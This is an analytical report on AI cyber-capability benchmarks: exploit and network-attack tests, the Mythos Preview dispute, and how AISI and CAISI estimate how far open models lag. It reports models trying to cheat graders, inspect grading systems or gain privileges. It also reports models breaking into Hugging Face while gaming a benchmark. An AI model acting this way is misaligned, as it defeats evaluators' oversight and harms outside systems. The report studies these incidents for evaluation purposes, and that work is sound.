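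Testers can avoid many of these arguments by making cheating fail while the model is still working, so that it has to go back to the real task. ExploitBench runs without a network connection and checks each exploit repeatedly with memory rearranged, which defeats exploits that rely on a fixed value copied from an earlier run. When Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs, they found 429 submissions of this kind, none of which earned credit that way. They also found 19 attempts to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges and two attempts to write files in forbidden places, all of which failed. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts for the public models, so outsiders can check those runs, but they did not publish the transcripts for Mythos Preview.

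A strict grader can reject exploits that work. ExploitBench's test for code execution accepts only certain routes, so an exploit that ends in another way gets no credit for that flag. Lee and Brumley accept this because they want to measure how close a model comes to a realistic attack on a browser. ExploitGym accepts more routes but relies on a language model to judge whether the result is valid, and that judgment can be wrong.

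No grader can detect whether a model learned the answer during training. All 41 bugs in ExploitBench are public, and exploits or detailed write-ups exist for many of them. Lee and Brumley saw no model copy a known exploit line by line, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. For one bug, Mythos Preview used a technique that Lee had discussed privately with another researcher and dismissed as too complex. He says nobody had published the technique for that bug. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain the model's results, although it may have made some of the other bugs easier to exploit.

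## Which skills the test covers: finding flaws, exploiting them and attacking networks

ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a flaw, and other tests leave out other parts of an attack. "Cyber capability" covers at least four separate claims, so two evaluators who test different claims can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

### Four claims about one model

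A model might read the source code of a file-sharing program that a company runs on one of its servers, and notice that the program never checks the length of a file name. Finding a flaw like this is *vulnerability discovery*, and a flaw that the program's makers don't know about is a *zero-day*. Writing code that uses the flaw to take over the server is *exploit development*. The attacker then controls one machine, but still has to find passwords, move to other machines and reach the data worth stealing. Evaluators use the term *uplift* for how much more harm a particular attacker, such as a ransomware gang, would do with the model than without it.

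| Claim | Typical test | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws | Searching a real codebase | The code |
| Builds exploits | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | A known flaw |
| Carries an attack through a network | The Last Ones, CyScenarioBench | A simulated network, often with planted weaknesses |
| Helps an attacker do more harm | Comparing attackers with and without the model | The attackers |

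Evidence that a model has one of these skills is often weak evidence that it has the next, partly because many flaws are of little use to an attacker. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the benchmark's 898 known flaws can be used to run code on the target, even with standard protections off. GLM-5.1 exploited four of the 898, although it had a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it.

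An exploit that works in a test may also fail on software in everyday use. *ExploitGym* examined this by taking the flaws each model had exploited and turning the standard protections back on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, protections off | Same flaws, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's figure is 1.3 times GPT-5.5's in the first column and 2.1 times in the second, but which model leads depends on the target. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to GPT-5.5's three, while GPT-5.5 exploited eight in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system to Mythos Preview's three.

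Attacking a network takes additional skills, and they don't all improve together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from Sol's 85%, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. On evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

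Some tests mix finding flaws with exploiting them. When a model captured an ExploitGym flag through a flaw it hadn't been given, it had usually come across a better one nearby. In a few runs, the model judged the given flaw useless and looked for another by reading the source code or by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program random inputs until something breaks. The two models are nearly level when flags captured through any flaw count, with 210 for GPT-5.5 and 226 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview has a clear lead only when the model has to use the given flaw. GPT-5.5 may therefore be relatively better at finding other flaws to exploit, although some of those could have come from its training data.

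Official labels can mix the claims too. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. A model could meet either condition without the other, and the label alone doesn't tell a reader which one it met. A single test can produce evidence for both parts of the first condition. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a set of 20 known flaws to exploit, and the model found and used two unknown ones along the way. (Fortune calls this test ExploitBench, but describes it as OpenAI's own, and it is much smaller than Carnegie Mellon's set of 41.)

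### The argument over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting flaws. Three weeks later AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, which the software developer Willison (2026) summarised as showing that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities. In AISI's tasks, a model has to find and then exploit a weakness, usually one that the designers put into a small exercise. Similar results on those tasks are poor evidence that the two models are equally good at finding unknown flaws in a large program.

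Epoch AI's review in June treated the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, including AISI's CTF tasks and ranges, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and several tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was above it. The stronger of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, which Anthropic's partners received, was about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This means that a model this good would have arrived about 7 months later if progress had continued at its earlier pace. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

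The index is good evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, since even the bottom of its interval is 3 months ahead, but weaker evidence that it was ahead of GPT-5.5. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of roughly 3 months and 1.2 months, so if the errors are independent, the 4-month gap between the models is about 1.2 standard errors (4 / √(3² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.2). The errors probably aren't independent, because a mistake in the trend line would shift both models in the same direction, and that would make the gap stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at exploits, and the best support for that comes from individual tests, such as ExploitGym with protections on.

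Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, which is Anthropic's test of stealing from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Only SCONE-bench requires the model to find an unidentified flaw in real source code. The index therefore mostly measures exploit-writing and network attack, and treating it as a measure of general "cyber capability" assumes that the model improved as much at finding flaws.

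### Why the older benchmarks showed a tie

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score close to the highest achievable score. Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks, of which 85 are easy for both, five are faulty and impossible to solve, and ten are hard. If the weaker model solves two of the hard tasks and the stronger solves eight, they score 87% and 93%. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a careful tester might report that the two are about equal. On 100 hard tasks of the same kind, the scores would be 20% and 80%.

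The highest achievable score on a test is often below 100%, which makes saturation easy to miss. In CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known flaws, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. It treated 95% as the maximum score and suspected that the true maximum was lower. Mythos Preview had roughly reached the maximum on both CyberGym and Cybench, a set of 40 competition tasks, so a model with similar scores could still have been much less capable.

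The highest possible score on ExploitGym is also well below 100%, because many of its flaws can't lead to code execution. If 65% of the flaws can, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the possible total, rather than 17% of all the flaws. That still leaves plenty of room to tell strong models apart.

The new benchmarks came late, which made the argument worse. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, so the company relied on examples of flaws that the model had found and exploited. Outsiders could compare the model with GPT-5.5 only on older tests, which showed little difference between the two. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in May, after many people had made up their minds.

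### Did it find flaws that other models would have missed?

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest is a private Anthropic test in which a model searches open-source programs for a flaw and must at least make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5%, a ratio of about 1.2. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, they scored 29.2% and 16.6%, a ratio of about 1.8. The difference is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview's advantage is smaller in finding flaws than in carrying out attacks, because ratios shrink anyway as scores approach 100%.

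The most dramatic evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies were searching much harder than before.

Suppose a company used to spend $1 million a month searching for serious flaws and found 100, or one per $10,000. If it now spends $3.6 million and finds 360, the cost per flaw is unchanged and the new model may have added nothing. If it spends only $2 million to find 360, it is finding 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar. Even an unchanged cost would suggest some improvement, because the easiest flaws tend to be found first and later ones should cost more. Nobody has published the spending figures needed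 to tell these cases apart. Some participants also used other companies' models. When Palo Alto Networks said that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

Sceptics most often cite the case of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes it in posts that appear alongside *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). He was offered access to Mythos but never received it. Instead, someone with access scanned about 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing".

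New bugs in curl were unusually hard to find because other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that each fix left fewer bugs for the next tool to find. That earlier tools found more bugs therefore isn't evidence that they were better. A fair comparison would run Mythos Preview and its rivals on the same version of the code, from before any of them had led to fixes.

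Epoch AI inferred from this case that earlier tools seemed to have already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but those tools hadn't found every flaw in curl. A few weeks after the scan, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for the project. At the end of June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had discovered six of 18 recently disclosed curl vulnerabilities. Unless most of these flaws entered the code after 6 May, Mythos Preview's scan missed them. However, Stenberg couldn't run a second scan or try different prompts. The case shows that one scan with Mythos Preview wasn't a great advance on what curl's developers already had, but it doesn't show how the model would have done with the effort that went into finding the other flaws.

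AISLE made the broadest case against Mythos Preview's importance. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was harder. One model reconstructed it fully, another did so partly, and a third labelled the code robust.

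Recognising a flaw in this way is much easier than finding it. Fort had already picked out the faulty function and told the models where an attacker's data came in, so they mostly had to identify what was wrong. In a real search, a model has to go through thousands of functions, nearly all of them sound, and recognise sound code as well as faulty code.

A reader made this point after publication, and Fort tested it. He gave six models the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that flagged every faulty function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce ten real findings and about 6,660 false alarms. A repaired function probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code, so the false-alarm rate on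 ordinary code would be lower. But even if the model flagged 1% of sound functions, only one warning in 11 would be real.

Fort acknowledges that his experiment doesn't test searching a whole codebase. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow down the code and check the results, which leaves the model with the easier part of the job. AISLE's record supports this argument better than the experiment does. Since mid-2025, its system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. This is good evidence that AI systems could find flaws in real software before Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that small open models are enough, because AISLE's system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

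Fort largely agrees with Anthropic about exploits. The full FreeBSD exploit needed over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, but nobody tested those workarounds.

Anthropic's claim about exploits is therefore well supported, and the sceptics have a reasonable case on discovery. Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may be mainly that it can check its findings. A model that can write an exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which would save maintainers a lot of work. Epoch AI cites both Cloudflare and curl as reporting few false alarms. For curl, that is true of the 20 or so ordinary bugs in the report, but not of the five supposed vulnerabilities, only one of which was confirmed.

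### Networks without defenders

A different problem with tests of network attack is how closely the simulated network resembles a company's. The ranges that AISI used for its comparisons up to July 2026 had no active defenders, little or no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that guessed 500 passwords in a minute would get the same mark as one that quietly found the right password in a file, even though at many companies the guessing would lock accounts and prompt an investigation.

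AISI knew about this weakness by 2025, when Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons for moving beyond CTF tasks. In April 2026 AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

Zero Energy, AISI's later range, is closer to a real company's network. According to Help Net Security, it has three separate groups of Windows machines for the company's office, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection software on its computers. It still has no security team, human or AI, and it is small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Some of these differences make the attack easier, but others may make it harder, because attackers often get in through old systems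 and careless users.

The range also tests a different mix of skills from The Last Ones. AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to find one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can both discover and exploit an attack path. Success on this range is therefore stronger evidence of discovery skill than success on The Last Ones, but the models' unintended head start inside the network makes it weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI will test both starting positions in the next version.

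Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra appear to contradict AISI's. AISI reported that the model could take over a "hardened" network without help, while Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". They probably use "hardened" differently. AISI means a well-configured company network, with one important Windows protection off and no one monitoring it. Irregular seems to mean individual products with all their defences in place, since its conclusion concerns real-world systems. An attacker can take over a company network by exploiting the trust between its machines, even if every product on it is hard to break.

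Neither result shows that a model could get past people who were looking for it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre made the same point about Zero Energy, though he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on Zero Energy went from none to every completed run, but Irregular's evasion scores barely changed. That is a reason for caution, because evasion is the skill that matters most against a security team.

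Academic groups have started to add defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that AI agents could alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, but they left warning signs, their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long attacks after the first break-in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a more direct experiment that runs the same attacking agent on the same network with and without AI defenders. The difference between the two success rates measures what the defenders contribute. AISI could do the same on Zero Energy, and companies would learn more from the result than from another successful attack without defenders.

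### What the Hugging Face breach can validate

One way to check whether tests reflect reality is to see whether models that score well can attack real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to do this should have surprised nobody. ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Irregular's two hardest suites had all indicated that models could find flaws, exploit them and chain the exploits together.

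The breach is strong evidence that these tests are more than games. The models used at least three unknown vulnerabilities across the systems of two companies, so they found flaws, exploited them and moved through real networks in a single attack. Nobody had designed the targets to be solvable. Epoch AI wrote its article after the breach, when it is easy to pick out the results that fit, but it had already warned in its June review that Mythos-level abilities would make successful attacks more common if they became widely available.

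One incident can't show which test was the best guide, because scores on all of Epoch AI's examples had risen together and any of them would have "predicted" the breach. It also can't show how high a model had to score to succeed, because no one has reported testing whether a weaker model would have failed in the same position. Nor can it give a success rate, because failed attacks are much less likely to make the news than successful ones.

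The success is also hard to attribute to a particular model, because GPT-5.6 Sol acted together with a stronger one. The breach therefore doesn't show what Sol could have done alone. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved, so the incident can't confirm Astra's scores. Nobody had asked the models to attack the company. Benchmarks measure how well a model attacks when told to, and a high score doesn't predict whether it will pick its own targets.

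The breach is weakest as evidence of uplift because the models ran inside a leading AI company with safeguards disabled, and a criminal would not use them that way. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but more detail is needed to tell whether the attackers would have managed as well without AI.

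Measuring uplift requires comparing how people perform with and without the model. A tester could give the same defended range to two groups of people with similar skills, let one group use the model, and count how many in each group succeed. If 8 of 40 succeed without it and 20 of 40 with it, the uplift for people at that skill level is 30 percentage points. Experts might gain less, because they could already do most of the work, or more, because they would know when the model was wrong, and the model's solo score on the range doesn't show which.

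## From scores to "months behind": how evaluators combine and compare results

Public discussion of open-weight models usually focuses on how many months they are behind the frontier, and few readers outside the field would know how to interpret an ExploitBench score. Evaluators can't measure this lag directly, so they estimate it from models' scores and release dates, and AISI and CAISI do this in different ways. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind, while AISI estimated about five.

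### Matching a model to an earlier one

AISI uses the simpler method. It runs open and closed models on the same tasks, finds a closed model that scored similarly to the open one and was at the frontier when released, and counts the time between their release dates as the lag. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Opus 4.6 (February), so it was four months behind. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025), so it was just under seven months behind. AISI therefore reported an overall lag of 4 to 7 months.

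The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error. The method also measures each lag from an earlier model's release date, so only certain values are possible. If GLM-5.2 had done a little worse on the narrow tasks and AISI had matched it with Opus 4.5, its lag on those tasks would have been nearly seven months instead of four.

AISI says the gap used to be 6 to 10 months and has since narrowed. The earlier estimate comes from its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has not published those results for each model, so outsiders can't tell whether that estimate also combines narrow tasks and cyber ranges.

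*How far behind are open models?* applies this method more systematically, across 17 benchmarks, none of them a dedicated cyber test. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

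The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of mark. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones once. If the mark is a single completion, K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If the mark is the average number of steps, K3's 17 is close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, and the lag is five months. If the mark is running arbitrary code on an ExploitBench target, K3 never passed it, so the lag is still growing.

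### Putting every model on one scale

CAISI combines many benchmarks before it looks at any dates, using item response theory (IRT). Psychologists developed IRT for exams, and CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its formula is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

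σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, θ − δ is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the results. A task that most models fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. Because each task has its own difficulty estimate, models that took different tests can still appear on the same chart.

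CAISI publishes the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10. A model with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1 to 1. An extra 400 points raises its odds to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. An extra 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, raising them to about 3.16 to 1, or about 76%.

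| Chance of success at first | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Odds are easy to confuse with probability. The Decoder described 400 points as "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task", which would turn a 50% chance into 500%. A claim that 200 points make success "three times more likely" has the same problem, since three times 50% is 150%. Both descriptions are nearly right for tasks that a model almost never solves, as the first row shows, but badly wrong for the rest.

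To get from points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It then fits a straight line through the American frontier models, starting with o1, where a frontier model is one that scored higher than every earlier American model. The lag is the horizontal distance between a model and the line:

lag = model's release date − date when the line reached the model's score

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored the model at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

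CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. The American frontier gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points is only about half a month of progress. That margin covers luck on the tasks CAISI used, but not the effect of choosing different tasks, which can be much larger.

Kimi K3's position on the cyber chart is less certain. UK AISI / CAISI give it a wider interval than any other model because its estimate is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models were also tested on other cyber skills. At 60 points a month, an interval of plus or minus 120 points would be plus or minus two months. Even a wide interval is reliable only if K3 is about as good at other cyber work as it is at exploiting Chrome's V8 engine. K3 also came between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on The Last Ones, so its rank is probably right,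 but its distance from them in months is much less certain.

### One ability for every task

CAISI's formula gives each model a single θ. If Opus 4.6 has a higher θ than V4 Pro, its predicted chance of solving each task is higher, whether the task is a geometry problem or a hacking exercise. CAISI says it chose this version of IRT, the simplest, because it predicts results well. More complicated versions can estimate several abilities for each model, but they need more data.

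V4 Pro doesn't fit the assumption well. Opus 4.6 leads it by 199 points, so Opus 4.6's odds of success on any task should be about three times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems. If those problems were all equally hard, Opus 4.6 should have scored about 90%, but it scored 72%. Differences in difficulty between the problems would shrink the predicted lead but not reverse it.

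Averaging CAISI's benchmarks within each of its five domains shows how uneven the comparison is:

| Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 32% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 59% | 70% |
| Natural sciences | 82% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| Average of the five | 63% | 71% |

An evaluator who tested only science and mathematics would find the two models level and put V4 Pro about two months behind, since Opus 4.6 came out in February. One who tested only cyber and abstract reasoning would find a wide gap. Both would have done the scoring and statistics correctly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single "distance" because doing so hides which capabilities the models have.

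Cyber skills are uneven too. In November, the Israeli firm A Security tested models on purpose-built web applications with planted flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, as did Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On this test, the open-weight models weren't behind. But each test network had only 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw. A Security's four-agent system also did part of the work, and the test left out Anthropic's models.

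### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight?

At least five estimates of V4 Pro's lag are in circulation:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI reads them | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | Frontier models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
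| CAISI | Five domains, one of them cyber | About 8 months |

DeepSeek's own estimate, reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, is more modest than the two months that CAISI infers from the company's scores. In AISI's tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but got less far on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a frontier model even then. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4 Pro lags on long attacks.

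CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind on general ability, while AISI put it five months behind on cyber skill. GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of how much this difference in what they measured matters, because CAISI fitted separate models for its overall and cyber abilities. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind. On cyber it was four months behind. If the same two-month difference applied to V4 Pro, CAISI would have put it about six months behind on cyber, only one month more than AISI did.

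By this estimate, about two of the three months come from comparing general ability with cyber ability. V4 Pro's scores are a reason to doubt this. Cyber was one of the model's worst domains in CAISI's tests, and including it widened the gap between V4 Pro's average and Opus 4.6's from 6.1 points to 7.7. CAISI's report gives no separate cyber lag for V4 Pro, so the mix of domains could account for anywhere from zero to two months of the gap.

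The rest probably comes from the choice of cyber tasks. CAISI used only difficult CTF challenges, while 43 of AISI's 70 tasks were at the two easier levels, where saturation can hide differences between models. AISI's result on The Last Ones, its hardest test for V4 Pro, is also the closest to CAISI's estimate.

In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models are further behind on cyber than in general, the reverse of what CAISI found for GLM-5.2. The best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. A reader therefore cannot convert a general lag into a cyber lag by subtracting two months.

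### The criticism of CAISI's method

Two weeks after CAISI published its evaluation, Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks explain V4 Pro's low score: CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 (an abstract-reasoning test), and PortBench (CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages). Brand pointed out that Epoch AI's general index also uses IRT but has shown open models only 3 to 7 months behind since early 2025. He also thought that CAISI's simple scaffold causes it to underrate models trained to work inside tools such as Claude Code.

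The published scores support the claim about the three benchmarks. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. With those weights, ARC-AGI-2 contributes 3.4 points to Opus 4.6's lead in the average score, CTF-Archive 2.8 and PortBench 1.6. Together they make 7.8 points, slightly more than the whole lead of 7.7, so the two models are level on the other six benchmarks combined. (CAISI's scale also draws on some older benchmarks, so this is only an approximate check.)

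The three benchmarks may still be the right ones to use. Three of the other six are saturated mathematics tests, on which both models scored above 90%. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, so a developer would find it hard to train for them. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That is a good answer to any suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, but it can't show that weighting five domains equally is the right way to summarize a model's ability.

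Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI scored two of the three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive and used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole benchmark. If the true score were 40%, Opus 4.6's lead would shrink by 1.6 points, about a fifth, so the estimate can't account for most of the lead. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averages scores across tasks, which differs from the official method. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, against CAISI's 63% and 79%. CAISI's method lowered both American models' scores by about six points, so there is no sign that it put V4 Pro at a particular disadvantage.

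The same discussion shows how much the result depends on the conversion to months. If V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 were an official score, it would pass some thresholds that closed models had first passed five months earlier and others they had first passed eight or nine months earlier. The same score could therefore support either government's number.

The objection about scaffolds is harder to judge. CAISI chose equal effort over best effort to keep the scores comparable, and nobody has published a comparison that runs every model in its preferred tool. Brand and Lambert disagree about what one would show. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

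### How a faster frontier changes the lag

A lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. AISI tracks this with its time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of frontier models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

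The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it doesn't depend on any one model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after the revision and were well above even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't say whether they were the start of a new one. The evidence is weak at the long end of the scale, however, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

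The estimated doubling time also depends on the trend's starting date. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used similar methods and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

A doubling time converts a gap in ability into months:

lag = doubling time × log₂(closed model's horizon / open model's horizon)

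Suppose the best closed model can do one-hour tasks and the best open model can do 15-minute tasks. The closed model's horizon is four times as long, or two doublings. The same open model is then 16 months behind if horizons double every 8 months, but 9.4 months behind if they double every 4.7 months.

AISI's finding that the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 therefore has two possible readings. If the doubling time was 8 months for most of 2025 and then dropped to 4.7, the older lag meant that closed models' horizons were 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models', and the newer lag means they are 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. In that case open models did not catch up in ability, and the lag shrank because closed models now make the same gains in less time. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the older lag meant horizons 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, and open models did catch up. AISI's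 February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, which favours the second reading, but AISI describes the change as an acceleration, which favours the first.

The months matter more to defenders than the ratio, but neither government's method directly measures how long defenders have left to prepare. Both methods compare an existing open model with the earlier closed model it resembles. GLM-5.2's four-month lag is the time open developers took to match Opus 4.6, which came out before the jump in ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match that jump. GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's cyber index also corresponds to closed models from before the jump.

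With CAISI's trend line, each new frontier model can also change the lags of older models. Suppose American models score 600, 720 and 840 points in months 0, 4 and 8, and a Chinese model scores 780 in month 8. The line reached 780 in month 6, so the Chinese model is two months behind. In month 10, an American model scores 1,100. The best-fitting line through all four American models is steeper and reaches 780 in about month 4.7, so the Chinese model is now 3.3 months behind, although its score and release date are the same. AISI's method avoids this problem because the release date of a matching model never changes. Two lags that CAISI published months apart may come from different lines, so a reader who wants to compare them should first recalculate both using the newer line.

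## Incentives, mandates and access

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, while AISI estimated five. Some readers will suspect that bias, rather than the choice of tasks or trend lines, explains the difference, because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry and a longer lag makes that industry look better. Other evaluators also have interests. But people can easily allege bias when they dislike a result, so the allegation needs checking as carefully as the result does.

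### What each evaluator stands to gain or lose

CAISI's job includes comparing Chinese and American models. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. One stated purpose was to give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan also include studying whether Chinese models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points, according to a letter to Lutnick from Democratic congressman Khanna (2026).

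CAISI's staff also have reason to fear displeasing the administration. Collin Burns was removed as director in April after four days, and Khanna writes that many people blame the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press.

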